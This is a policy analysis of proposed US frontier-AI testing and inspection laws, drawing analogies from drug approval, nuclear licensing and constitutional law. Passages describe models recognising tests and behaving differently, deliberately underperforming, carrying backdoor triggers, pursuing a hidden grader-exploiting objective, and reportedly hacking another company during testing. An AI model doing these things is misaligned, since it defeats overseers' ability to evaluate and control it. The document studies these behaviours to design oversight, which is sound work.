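Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy, whose laboratories already do classified work on nuclear weapons. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) analyses the Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act, which Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, proposed in July 2026. Neither proposal has become law.

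| | Hawley and Blumenthal | Warner |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10^26 operations | Capable of posing serious risks, or modifiable to do so, as judged by a new technical board |
| Tester | Department of Energy | NSA |
| What the developer hands over | On request: code, training data, weights and details of training | Weights, configuration files and the software needed to run the model |
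| Timing | No fixed period | At least 21 days before the model enters commerce |
| Penalty | At least $1 million a day | At least $100,000 a day, after notice and seven days to comply |

Both bills would give the government a copy of the weights, which the executive order doesn't require. With a copy, testers can retrain the model to see how easily its safeguards can be removed, and they can work without the developer watching. But they also have to keep the copy secure.

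For a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, a year of fines at Warner's minimum would cost 0.4 percent of revenue, and a year of Hawley-Blumenthal fines would cost 3.7 percent. A company in a close race might pay the smaller sum to avoid a three-week delay. This comparison somewhat understates the deterrent in Warner's proposal, because his figure is a minimum and a company that defied the NSA would face other problems as well.

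Neither bill requires a model to pass a test before release. Warner's bill has the NSA share guidance that developers may ignore. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill forbids releasing a model without taking part in the programme, as a licensing law might, but a developer that hands over everything the department asks for has complied, however alarming the results. Because the bill sets no deadline, officials could still come close to vetoing a release by repeatedly asking for more material.

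Warner's bill has the opposite problem. It gives testers 21 days, and King & Spalding find nothing in it that delays release if testing is unfinished. American drug law once worked much the same way. Under a 1938 statute, an application to sell a new drug took effect automatically after 60 days unless the FDA objected. In September 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer, thought the safety evidence was poor and repeatedly declared the application incomplete, which restarted the 60 days each time. She was still doing so when doctors in Germany and Australia linked the drug to severe birth defects. In 1962 Congress abolished the automatic approval.

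Congress could do the same for AI by making release wait for the test results. But then a shortage of testers would hold up good models as well as bad ones. By June the US Tech Force, a federal programme that recruits technical specialists, had brought in only 10 people, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The FDA had a similar shortage in the 1980s, when it typically took more than two years to review a new drug. From 1992 Congress let it charge applicants fees to hire reviewers, and by the end of the decade the typical review took about a year. Frontier developers could easily afford such fees. The usual objection is that an agency comes to depend on the companies that pay it, which is a reason to set the fee in law and charge it whatever the verdict.

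ARI expects that the government can keep enough expertise for testing but not enough people to examine every developer continuously. ARI would let accredited private organisations take over part of the work once enough of them exist, but government examiners would always do a share.

### How a drug wins approval

In drug approval, the state mostly reviews evidence that the applicant produces. After laboratory and animal tests, a company asks the FDA for permission to try the drug on people, and may begin after 30 days unless the agency orders a hold. Phase 1 trials give the drug to perhaps 20 to 80 people to look for side effects and a safe dose. Phase 2 trials test the drug's effectiveness in up to a few hundred patients, and Phase 3 trials do so in several hundred or several thousand. The company then applies for approval, and the FDA aims to decide within 10 months of accepting a standard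 application, or six months for a priority one.

The company bears the burden of proof throughout. It must show with "substantial evidence" that the drug works, and that it is safe for its intended use. If the evidence is inconclusive, the drug stays off the market. The June order, by contrast, gives officials no power to keep an AI model off the market if they find the evidence inconclusive after 30 days.

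Drug approval is slow and expensive. Human trials commonly take six to eight years, and only about one in ten drugs that enter them reaches the market. The application fee alone exceeds $4 million. Estimates of the full cost of each approved drug, including failures and the cost of capital, run from about $1 billion to more than $2.5 billion. For a similar process for AI, time is a much bigger obstacle than money. Frontier developers already spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model, but Anthropic went from its Mythos preview in April 2026 to Mythos 5 in June.

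### How a reactor gets a licence

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) controls the construction of nuclear plants as well as their operation. A company can obtain a construction permit and later an operating licence, or apply for a single combined licence. It submits a detailed safety analysis, pays for the NRC's time by the hour, and may face a hearing if local opponents request one. The combined licence for two reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia took nearly four years, from March 2008 to February 2012.

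New designs can take longer. NuScale, a developer of small reactors, spent more than $500 million preparing an application of about 12,000 pages, which it filed at the end of 2016. The NRC's staff finished their technical review in August 2020, and the NRC certified the design in January 2023. Building a reactor to that design still required separate permission. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to decide applications for new reactors within 18 months, a period that would still span several generations of AI models.

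A licence for each training run, similar to the construction permit for a nuclear reactor, would cover dangers that arise before a model is finished. But nobody can use a training plan to predict in detail what the model will be able to do, whereas an engineer can analyse a reactor's safety from drawings.

### An unstable product and no agreed measure

The NRC can judge a reactor design partly by its estimated chance of serious core damage, against a benchmark of no more than 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year. At that rate, a country with 100 reactors would have about one damaged core a century. Engineers estimate the chance from the failure rates of pumps, valves and power supplies, many of which they know from experience. There is no equivalent figure for AI. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, found that one proposed federal framework relied on evaluations of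 severe risk and measures of loss of control that do not yet exist.

A drug trial also lets regulators estimate an upper limit on the rate of a side effect, even if no patient in the trial had it. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no cases among n patients is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance at 5 percent gives an upper limit for p of roughly 3/n. A trial of 3,000 patients with no cases therefore suggests a rate below 1 in 1,000.

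If a model gives no dangerous answers in 3,000 test conversations, the same formula gives an upper limit of about 1 in 1,000 for the rate of such answers, but this result is less reassuring. At 100 million conversations a day, a rate just under that limit would still allow almost 100,000 dangerous answers daily. The formula also assumes that the tests are a fair sample of later use, but attackers search for the rare request that works and then share it.

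Models can also behave differently when tested. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. Drugs can't do this, but for years Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software recognised an official emissions test and cut pollution until it was over. Researchers exposed the higher emissions in 2014 by measuring exhaust on the road. Evaluators can similarly test AI models on tasks that closely resemble real work, examine their internal computations for signs that they recognise a test, and keep checking them after release. These methods make it harder for a dangerous model to pass, but a good result doesn't prove that a model is safe.

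Approval also assumes that the product stays the same. The FDA approves a particular molecule made in a particular way, and the maker needs further approval for important changes. AI developers retrain models, alter their instructions and connect them to new tools after release, and any of these can change how a model behaves. Officials therefore have good reason to ask for models close to their final form, as they did in August. The FDA has already faced this problem with medical devices that contain AI. Since 2022 the law has let a manufacturer get a plan of future changes approved in advance and then make them without a new application. A licence for a frontier model could treat small updates similarly, provided the plan set measurable limits.

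A pass mark requires an agreed measure of safety, and lasting approval requires a stable product, but a government could adopt other parts of drug licensing without either. It could require the developer to produce the evidence, charge it for the review, and widen access in stages, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6. It could also let officials hold a release for stated reasons, with a right of appeal. But without an agreed measure of safety, those reasons would rest heavily on judgment, and a company that lost would have grounds to call the decision arbitrary.

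### Harm before release

In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that its models had hacked into another company, Hugging Face. Anthropic later confirmed three similar incidents involving its own models. The intrusions happened while OpenAI and Anthropic were running their own tests, so a review just before release would come too late to prevent such harm. Asking for nearly finished models delays the review further. Warner's deadline has the same weakness, because it is set by counting back from the day a model enters commerce.

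Drug regulators closed a similar gap after thalidomide. The American manufacturer never won approval, but it had given the drug to more than 1,000 doctors for what it called investigation, and some of their patients had children with birth defects. The reforms that followed introduced the requirement to get clearance before testing a drug on people.

ARI would close the gap for AI by counting a developer's internal use as deployment, so that federal standards and examinations applied to it. Developers would also report confidentially on how far they had automated their own research, both every quarter and within four business days of any major change. DiMolfetta (2026) reported on the group's disclosure plan in October in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*. Requiring permission for all internal use would be much harder, because developers run experimental versions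 of their models every day and would need an official's consent for ordinary research. A narrower rule could require permission only before a developer gives a new model access to the internet or lets it work without supervision.

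## Inspecting a developer: premises, records and the model itself

A test before release covers one model for a few weeks, so officials learn little from it about how the developer guards its weights, what its staff do with models that never go on sale, or whether anyone hid a bad result. To find out, inspectors have to visit the developer, read its records, question its staff and work with the model themselves. The FDA has long done the equivalent in drug factories, and its rules cover most of the ways a company can obstruct an inspection.

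### An FDA inspection from start to finish

The FDA schedules routine plant inspections by risk, taking into account how dangerous the product is, past recalls and the date of the last inspection. It also carries out "for-cause" inspections after a complaint or other sign of poor quality. FDA's *Annual Report on Inspections of Establishments* counts 3,377 routine and 355 for-cause inspections of drug and device makers in the year to September 2025. That is about one inspection for every 11 or 12 registered establishments.

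Drug factories usually get no warning of either kind of visit. The FDA gives notice when it is deciding on a new application and before most visits abroad. However, Pharma Manufacturing (2025) reported that the agency had begun making more surprise visits to foreign plants.

Section 374 of the U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs* lets inspectors enter "at reasonable times" and examine equipment, materials and labels, once they have shown their credentials and given written notice. In a factory that makes drugs for people, they can also examine any records, processes and controls that bear on whether the drugs are lawful. If they take samples, they must leave a receipt. Congress exempted financial and pricing data, most personnel data and much research data. An AI inspection law could not copy the research exemption, because most of a developer's evidence about what its models can do is research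 data.

The FDA can also ask for records before a visit or in place of one. It must describe what it wants and give a reason, and the company bears the cost. In the year to September 2025, the agency used 141 of these requests to help decide on drug applications, with about three quarters going to foreign manufacturers, according to the FDA's *Report on the State of Pharmaceutical Quality*. Such requests are cheap and would suit a check on an AI developer's security policies, but they reveal only what the company wrote down.

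Before they leave, inspectors must give the firm a written report of the bad conditions they saw, in practice a list of observations on Form 483. The FDA later classifies the inspection as needing no action, voluntary action by the firm, or official action by the agency. Of 1,309 inspections of human-drug plants in the same year, including 61 by foreign regulators, 22 percent led to no action, 60 percent to voluntary action and 18 percent to official action. Inspectors therefore found something objectionable in almost four out of five inspections, and the firm could usually fix it without official action.

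The firm answers the observations in writing. If the FDA is not satisfied, it can send a warning letter, stop imports or go to court. It sent more than 125 warning letters to drug manufacturers in 2025, according to the agency's *Office of Compliance 2025 Annual Report* (2026).

A warning letter can arrive long after an inspection. Inspectors were at the factory of K.C. Pharmaceuticals, a Californian company, from 20 January to 13 February 2026. Five days after they left, the company recalled products it had made between March and November 2024, according to RAPS's *FDA warns drugmakers in India, China, and the US for GMP issues*. It answered the inspectors' observations on 10 March. The warning letter, FDA's *K.C. Pharmaceuticals, Inc* (2026), is dated 12 August, 180 days after the inspection ended. An AI developer could replace the inspected model in that time. An AI inspectorate would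 therefore need to get most of its results from the list of observations it left on the last day, with a short deadline for the reply.

### The penalty for obstruction

A company with something to hide would pay a modest fine to keep inspectors out, so in 2012 Congress tied the penalty to the product. Under 21 U.S.C. 351(j), a drug counts as adulterated if its maker "delays, denies, or limits an inspection" or refuses entry. Selling an adulterated drug is illegal, so a company that obstructs an inspection can lose its American market even if nothing is wrong with the drug. The refusal is also an offence in itself. Companies seldom make the FDA seek a warrant. In fiscal 1988 it sought warrants from the courts for only 12 of more than 20,000 inspections.

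FDA's *Circumstances that Constitute Delaying, Denying, Limiting, or Refusing a Drug or Device* (2024) lists tactics for obstructing inspections that the agency has encountered or expects to encounter. For example, a firm may leave the inspector in a conference room without documents or anyone who can answer questions, or send its staff home and say that nothing is in production. It may also delete columns from a spreadsheet before handing it over, or lock the file so that nobody can sort it.

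AI developers could do much the same, for example by switching off an experimental model for the week or exporting its logs without the field that identifies who was using it. The FDA accepts reasonable explanations for delay, such as the need for inspectors to put on protective clothing before entering a sterile area. A developer could similarly insist on security checks before anyone enters a room where the weights can be accessed.

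The FDA uses the rule. *Pharmaceutical Manufacturer obstructs FDA Inspection* reports that the agency sent a warning letter to a Chinese company that had restricted an inspection in March 2024. RAPS's *FDA warns drugmakers for GMP and BIMO violations, records refusal* reports that Aeroflex, a Brazilian manufacturer, did not answer an October 2025 records request or several reminders, and that the FDA warned it might withhold approval of any new application that named the firm. In 2025 the agency added 76 firms to its import alerts over manufacturing standards, and 55 of those additions came from records requests, failures to answer them, or laboratory tests.

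The equivalent rule for AI would make it unlawful to offer a model while its developer was obstructing an inspection. This would give a company that sells access to a chatbot a strong incentive to cooperate. It would not affect Cedar, the hypothetical firm that sells nothing, unless the law also barred Cedar from using the model internally. The rule could also be too severe to use, since officials would hesitate to withdraw a model that millions of people rely on over a file that arrived three days late. A daily fine for delay, with the ban reserved for outright refusal or deception, would be a more credible threat.

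### Inspectors who never leave

Years can pass between FDA visits to the same factory, but the NRC keeps full-time inspectors, normally at least two, at every operating nuclear power plant. It introduced these resident inspectors in the late 1970s and expanded the programme after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Under the commission's rules (10 CFR 50.70), the plant must give them free office space and the same access as regular employees, without delay. Staff may not warn each other that an inspector is coming. The NRC normally moves resident inspectors to another site within seven years so that they don't become too friendly with the people they inspect.

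Resident inspectors see a site on ordinary days as well as on days the company has prepared for, but they can still miss things. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking boric acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the coolant. Resident inspectors were at the plant while the damage developed. In 2006, the operator agreed to pay $28 million to resolve a criminal case over false statements its staff had made to the NRC.

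Resident inspectors would suit frontier AI in that there are few developers and their models change from week to week. Placing two at each of the five largest American developers would take only ten people. But a reactor is in one place, while a developer's researchers may work from home and its chips may be in another state. A resident AI inspector would learn less from an office on site than from a login that showed which models were running, who was using them and which security alarms had gone off.

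The advocacy group ARI proposes something close to this, a standing federal team modelled on the Federal Reserve's supervision of the largest banks. Bank supervision has sometimes failed. Examiners noticed many of Silicon Valley Bank's weaknesses but did not make it fix them in time, and the bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it collapsed in March 2023.

### What inspectors can learn from a model

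An inspector who gets into the building still needs access to the model, and researchers distinguish several levels of access. The lowest is black-box access, in which the inspector sends the model text and reads the replies, as a customer would. This can prove that a model will do something dangerous, but it can't rule out dangerous behaviour. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) explains that testers can sample only a tiny part of the possible inputs, and that the results depend heavily on how well they write their prompts. Black-box methods are also unreliable at finding backdoors, which are hidden triggers that switch on a particular behaviour.

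Backdoors are hard to find largely because there are so many possible triggers. If a trigger consists of three consecutive tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, there are 10^15 possibilities. An inspector who tested 10,000 a second would need about 3,200 years to test them all. With access to the weights, the inspector can calculate which changes to the input push the model towards a suspected behaviour, and use the results to guide the search. This is much faster, but it may still fail, and the inspector needs some idea of which behaviour to look for.

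A model's activations are the numbers it computes between receiving an input and producing an output. Researchers with access to these numbers can train a simple classifier on them to detect, for instance, signs that the model has recognised a test. Fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further, can be used to test its safeguards. It can also expose a model that does badly in tests on purpose, since a few correct examples are often enough to bring back the hidden ability.

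| Access | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Dangerous answers, weak safeguards | Rare triggers, abilities that the model doesn't display |
| Activations and fine-tuning | Some signs of test recognition, abilities behind the safeguards | Behaviour that nobody thought to look for |
| Full weights | Weak points that a guided search can find, whether the file has changed | The reason the model behaves as it does |
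| Training records and logs | What the developer trained the model to do, and what the model has done | Anything the developer never recorded or has deleted |

Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that black-box access was not enough for a rigorous audit. An experiment by Anthropic researchers the following year supported this. They trained a model with a hidden objective of exploiting errors in the system that graded its answers, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the weights and training data found the objective, while the fourth, which could only send queries, did not. This was a single experiment with a planted flaw, and the training data contained strong clues that a real developer's records might not.

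Outside investigators still have much less access than the successful teams had. *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026) describes third-party access as often limited to queries and dependent on the developer's discretion. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (August 2026) gives an external regulator called in after an incident as the typical example of an investigator who has only inputs, outputs and visible behaviour to examine.

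It would be safer for a law to list what an inspector can access than to use labels such as "grey-box access", because researchers disagree on what they mean. *AI Forensics* uses "grey-box access" to mean access to logs, prompts and records of the model's actions, but nothing from inside the model. *Expanding External Access* uses it to mean access to activations and fine-tuning. A legal right to "grey-box access" could therefore lead to disputes over what it covers. For inspections after an incident, logs should come first on the list because only they can show what the model did, while the weights can help to show what it is capable of.

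### A week at Alder

Alder, the invented company with a popular chatbot and a model trained with 5 × 10^26 operations, has reported that an unreleased model reached the open internet during a test. Suppose a law gives federal inspectors full powers, and six of them arrive without warning on Monday morning.

| Day | What they request | Who sees it | Where the work happens | What would suggest concealment |
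|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | A halt to all deletion of records; a list of models in internal use | The whole team | Alder's offices | Files deleted since the incident; a running model missing from the list |
| Tuesday | Logs of the test, network traffic, staff messages about it | Two security specialists | Read-only terminals at Alder | Gaps in the numbering; times that disagree with the internet provider's records |
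| Wednesday | Interviews with eight employees | Two inspectors and the employee's own lawyer | A private room, with no managers present | Rehearsed answers; accounts that contradict the logs |
| Thursday | The model with and without safeguards, and permission to fine-tune it | Two machine-learning specialists | Alder's machines, cut off from every network | A weights file that doesn't match the logs |
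| Friday | A year of chip-use records | One data-centre specialist | Alder's offices and its main data centre | Computation that no declared project explains |

The tests on Thursday run on Alder's own machines so that the government doesn't create another copy of the weights that could be stolen. Alder's engineers keep the machines working but don't see the questions, because they could use them to train the next model to pass. Afterwards the inspectors wipe their questions from the machines' storage, and Alder checks that no weights have left the room.

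The inspectors also have to check that Alder has given them the right model. They can do this with a hash, a short code that a program calculates from the weights file and that changes if any number in the file changes. If Alder's systems recorded the hash when the incident happened, the inspectors can compare it with the hash of the file they were given. A hash first calculated on Thursday can't show which model was running during the incident, so the law should require developers to record hashes routinely.

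Nobody can read all the logs in a day. If Alder has altered 1 percent of them, a random sample of 300 has a 95 percent chance of including at least one altered log (1 − 0.99^300). If it has altered only one log in 10,000, the chance falls to 3 percent. The inspectors should therefore concentrate on the hours around the incident and use random samples only to check the rest.

On Friday the inspectors compare the declared training with records of chip use. On the 100,000-chip cluster from the registration example, running at 40 percent of its maximum speed, the declared 5 × 10^26 operations take about 145 days. If the records show 190 days of use, the other 45 days amount to about 1.6 × 10^26 operations, enough to train a second model above the reporting threshold. The extra use may have an innocent explanation, such as failed runs or serving customers, but Alder ought to have logs that support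 it.

The interviews matter because a company can falsify its records from the start. Ranbaxy, an Indian drug maker, gave regulators invented test data for years. A former executive, Dinesh Thakur, alerted the FDA in 2005, and in 2013 a Ranbaxy subsidiary pleaded guilty to criminal charges as part of a $500 million settlement. ARI would let a report from a protected whistleblower trigger a for-cause examination of an AI developer.

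Before leaving, the inspectors give Alder a written list of what they found. Their visit is short at one week, compared with the more than three weeks the FDA spent at K.C. Pharmaceuticals. A week is probably enough to work out how one test went wrong, but not to judge the whole company.

### Government examiners or private verifiers

No American law is designed for an inspection like the one at Alder. Section 705 of the Defense Production Act, the basis for the 2023 reporting duty, allows the government to inspect premises and records and take sworn testimony, but only where necessary to administer the act. Using it to investigate an escaped model would probably lead to a lawsuit.

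The FRONTIER Act would rely mainly on private firms to inspect developers. One early reader complained that the bill gave officials no power to investigate, and the July text from the U.S. House of Representatives does not let the Commerce Department issue a subpoena, enter a building or question an employee. But the department could get information through the verification organisations hired by very large developers, of which there are about five. These developers would have to give their verifier unredacted records and access to staff and systems. The verifier would report to the department and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. The department could also order an extra assessment whenever it needed one, for instance after an incident, and ask for the material behind any report.

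The bill's timetable is much faster than the FDA's. A developer has 14 days to say how it will correct the faults identified in a report, the verifier has seven more days to assess the response, and the department receives the outcome within 30 days of the original report.

A developer that shuts out its verifier faces a fine of up to $1 million a day. The clause that sets this fine omits the duty to give the Commerce Department supporting material, which looks like a drafting error. If a developer refused to provide that material, the government would have to ask a court for an injunction.

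For the next tier down, including the invented firm Birch, the bill requires only a yearly audit. The developer may forbid the auditor to copy documents or take notes. If Birch had an incident like Alder's, the department would receive a report but could not order an inspection. The report would give the date, the reason the event counted as an incident, whether it involved internal use, and anything else that later regulations required.

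Verifiers also have a conflict of interest, because the companies they check choose and pay them. For example, TÜV Rheinland, a private German certifier, for years approved the quality system of PIP, a French manufacturer that filled many of its breast implants with cheap industrial silicone. TÜV Rheinland announced its visits in advance, and PIP hid the evidence before each one. French government inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010.

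The FRONTIER Act tries to prevent this by licensing only verifiers that can demonstrate their independence from the AI industry, and by revoking the licence of any verifier that passes unsafe models. But the Act also weakens verifiers' incentive to be careful, because a licensed verifier would be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed, unless its wilful misconduct had caused death or serious injury.

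ARI would bring in private verifiers gradually, because no healthy market in them exists yet. At first, only government examiners would inspect developers. In the next phase, each developer would also be examined by a verifier it chose. Later, a second verifier assigned by the government could replace most of the government's examinations. Developers would pay into a fund, from which the regulator would pay the verifiers. The regulator would also limit how much of a verifier's income came from any one developer. Verifiers would lose their protection from lawsuits as the government came to depend on them. ARI would let them judge whether a developer follows its own safety framework, but only officials could decide whether the framework was good enough.

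ARI's plan guards better against verifiers becoming beholden to the developers they inspect, but it needs skilled public employees from the first day, and the government has struggled to hire them. The FRONTIER Act needs fewer, though the Commerce Department would still need someone who can recognise a poor report. Because there are so few very large developers, a sensible compromise would be for the government to assign private verifiers to developers for routine work and send federal inspectors after an incident.

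Either approach needs more qualified people than there are now. *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie report on California's law, concludes that the state will have to strengthen its system of evaluation and assessment. The later jobs of the report's contributors suggest how small the field is. One has joined Anthropic, another OpenAI, and a third the California office that receives the developers' filings.

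## Constitutional limits on filing and inspection in the United States

A developer that objects to a filing duty or an inspection can argue in court that the demand is an unreasonable search, forces the company to speak, takes property without payment, or was never authorised by Congress. Courts have decided very few of these questions for AI, so most of the law comes from cases about hotels, pesticides, pregnancy clinics and farms.

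### The warrant rule

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches of businesses as well as homes. In September 1975 a federal workplace-safety inspector asked to inspect an electrical and plumbing firm in Idaho, and the owner refused because the inspector had no warrant. The statute didn't require a warrant, but the Supreme Court held in *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978) that the Constitution required one.

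An inspector can get such a warrant without evidence of a violation by showing that the visit meets reasonable standards set by law or by the agency, for example that the agency chose the business under a general plan with neutral criteria. An AI inspectorate could choose developers by training computation and the date of the last visit. A judge can issue the warrant without telling the company, so the inspectors who arrived at Alder on a Monday morning could have brought one.

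The main exception is for "closely regulated" industries, whose owners can expect little privacy. The Supreme Court's *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) made that exception harder to use. Los Angeles required hotels to keep records of their guests and show them to any police officer on demand. An owner who refused could face six months in jail and a $1,000 fine. The Court struck down the inspection requirement by five votes to four, because owners could not have a neutral person review the demand before they faced punishment. It left the duty to keep the records in place, which helps the case for laws that would make AI developers keep logs.

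The city had argued that hotels were closely regulated. The Court replied that it had put only four industries in that category in 45 years: liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and car junkyards. Lower courts have added others, including drug manufacturing, but Little's *An "opportunity for precompliance review" is constitutionally required* reads the decision as restricting the exception for closely regulated industries.

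### Whether AI could be closely regulated

A new industry can qualify for inspection without a warrant. In *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), a case about stone quarries, the Supreme Court held that the test is how pervasive and regular the federal regulation is. If the Court had required a long history of regulation, it pointed out, a new and dangerous industry such as nuclear power could never qualify. In *Patel*, the Court looked for a "clear and significant risk to the public welfare", and the case for finding one is stronger for frontier AI than for hotels.

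Federal law imposes almost no duties specific to AI developers, and an inspection clause alone probably can't make AI development a closely regulated industry. In *Patel*, the Court said the city was wise not to argue otherwise about its own inspection law. A law like the FRONTIER Act, with registration, audits, incident reports and stop orders, would make the case for that status much stronger, but a court might still want to see the system working first.

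Warrantless inspections of a closely regulated industry must also pass a three-part test from *New York v. Burger* (1987), in which police had searched a Brooklyn junkyard for stolen car parts. First, the government needs a substantial interest in regulating the industry. Preventing a catastrophic accident or the theft of model weights would easily qualify. Second, inspections without a warrant must be necessary. The government would argue that a developer can alter its logs while inspectors wait. Los Angeles made a similar argument about hotel registers, and the Court rejected it because officers can get a warrant in advance and still surprise the owner.

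Third, the inspection programme must be certain and regular enough to replace a warrant. The law the Court approved in *Dewey* required officials to inspect underground mines at least four times a year. The Court also warned that owners may object if inspections are so random or infrequent that owners have no real reason to expect one. A clause that let officials inspect any developer whenever they liked would fail this part of the test.

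Drafters would therefore be unwise to rely on the exception. It would also help little with the laptops and papers that researchers keep at home, where the warrant rule is strictest.

### Subpoenas, landlords and private verifiers

An administrative subpoena is a written demand for records that officials can issue themselves, without suspecting a violation. The company can ask a judge to cancel it before any penalty applies. Under *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), courts enforce the subpoena if the agency has authority to issue it, the demand is reasonably definite and the information is relevant. In 2002, the Justice Department counted about 335 federal powers to issue such subpoenas.

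The drawback is that the delay gives a company time to tamper with its records. In *Patel*, the Court said that police who suspected a hotel owner would tamper with the register could guard it until a judge heard the objection. Nobody can physically guard logs spread across thousands of servers. The nearest equivalent is to require the company to stop all deletion and record a hash of every weights file as soon as the subpoena arrives, with a separate penalty for failing to do so.

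Officials can sometimes get a developer's information from another company. In *United States v. Miller* (1976) the Court held that a bank customer had no Fourth Amendment right in the bank's own records. If Alder rents its chips, officials could probably subpoena the chip owner's billing and usage records without Alder's consent and use them to find undeclared training. The Court limited this rule for phone-location data in 2018. Weights that a developer stores on rented machines also differ from the owner's records because they remain the developer's property.

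Using a private verifier does not necessarily avoid the Fourth Amendment. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Court treated drug tests by private railways as government searches because federal rules required some of them and strongly encouraged others. The U.S. House text of the FRONTIER Act does not provide for a judge to review a verifier's request before the daily penalty for refusing access begins. The Attorney General would have to sue to collect the penalty, but by then the developer might owe it for every day it had refused.

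The bill's second weak point is that it does not limit how prosecutors may use the unredacted reports and supporting material that the developer and verifier must give the Attorney General on request. The relaxed rules for administrative searches apply only if the main purpose is something other than ordinary crime control. Adding a sentence that restricts the material to enforcement of the act would make the disclosure requirement much easier to defend.

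### Facts about the company and opinions about the world

The First Amendment protects a right not to speak, and a reporting duty can violate that right. How strictly a court reviews the duty depends on what it requires the company to say.

The easiest standard for the government to meet comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might owe court costs. The Supreme Court held that a state can require businesses to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about their services if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and isn't unduly burdensome.

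*NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) limited the *Zauderer* standard. California required licensed pregnancy centres, many of them opposed to abortion, to post a notice that the state offered free or low-cost abortions. The Court refused to apply *Zauderer* because the notice described the state's services, not the centres' own, and the subject was highly controversial. It also rejected a requirement that unlicensed centres declare, in as many as 13 languages, that they had no licence. Although this was a plain fact about the centres themselves, the Court found the requirement too burdensome.

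The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, went further in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024). A California law required social media companies to report how they defined hate speech, extremism and disinformation, and what they did about each. The court thought these reports required companies to give opinions on contested political questions, and that the law would probably fail strict scrutiny, which requires the state to use the narrowest means of achieving a compelling goal. California agreed in 2025 not to enforce those reporting requirements.

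*Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, a climate-reporting decision of 9 November 2026, is a better guide to AI filings. A divided Ninth Circuit panel considered two California laws. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that Scope 1 emissions come from a company's own sources, Scope 2 from the energy it buys, and Scope 3 from suppliers, customers and others it doesn't control. The court let California require companies to report the first two. It applied intermediate scrutiny, which requires a substantial state interest and a reasonably close fit between the law and that interest, and it credited studies finding that such reporting cuts emissions by about 7 or 8 percent.

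The Scope 3 duty probably failed because it concerned the scattered conduct of other people. The second law, on climate-related financial risk, probably failed too. In the court's view, it demanded "subjective ideological assessments", according to WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026). These rulings are preliminary, and a larger panel or the Supreme Court could still change them.

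Applied to AI, the same reasoning would sort filings roughly as follows.

| What the developer must report | Closest comparison | Prospects in court |
|---|---|---|
| Training computation, hardware, security measures | Scope 1 and 2 emissions | Good |
| Incidents in its own systems | Scope 1 and 2 emissions | Good |
| An estimate of all harm done by its customers | Scope 3 emissions | Poor |
| A published opinion on whether a model's risks are acceptable | Climate-risk reports; *X Corp.* | Poor |

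Test results fall somewhere between fact and opinion. The FRONTIER Act would have large developers publish assessments of catastrophic risk under their own safety frameworks. A developer could argue that these assessments, like the climate-risk reports, are speculation about a contested subject. The government could answer that the company chose the tests and only has to publish what it found. The government's argument seems stronger for a measured score than for a forecast.

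The clause most open to constitutional challenge in the bill requires very large developers to post a summary and a redacted copy of the verifier's report on their websites. The verifier has to judge whether the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, so a developer would have to publish another firm's opinion of its model. The Commerce Department could avoid this problem by publishing the report instead.

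Keeping a filing confidential helps, but it doesn't remove the First Amendment problem. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit considered a California law requiring companies to report on how their online services might harm children. The state could see the reports only on request and had to keep them confidential. The court still thought the reporting requirement was probably unconstitutional, because it made companies form and record opinions about harm. The safest design is therefore a confidential filing of facts the developer already has.

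### The case against California's training-data law

Elon Musk's company xAI has already tested these arguments by challenging California's AB 2013. The law, in force since January 2026, requires developers of publicly available generative AI to post a summary of their training data, covering 12 topics according to Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026). xAI sued in December 2025, calling the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Fisher Phillips' *Court Upholds California AI Transparency Law*. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, thought the law was modest on its face but that the constitutional arguments were worth following.

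In early March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend California's training data disclosure law while xAI's case against it continued. He accepted that training datasets could be trade secrets, but found that xAI had described its own only in general and abstract terms. He wrote that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits", according to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026), but a company needs more than a possibility to get an injunction. Loring (2026) also notes that the judge did not declare the law constitutional.

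xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit. In the appeal, the Knight Institute's *x.AI LLC v. Bonta* brief argues for relaxed review of laws that require accurate information about commercial products. The court had not published a decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* The climate ruling should help California, since a training-data summary describes the company's own product. But the state would be on firmer ground if the law sent the sensitive details to a regulator and published only the rest.

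### Trade secrets in government files

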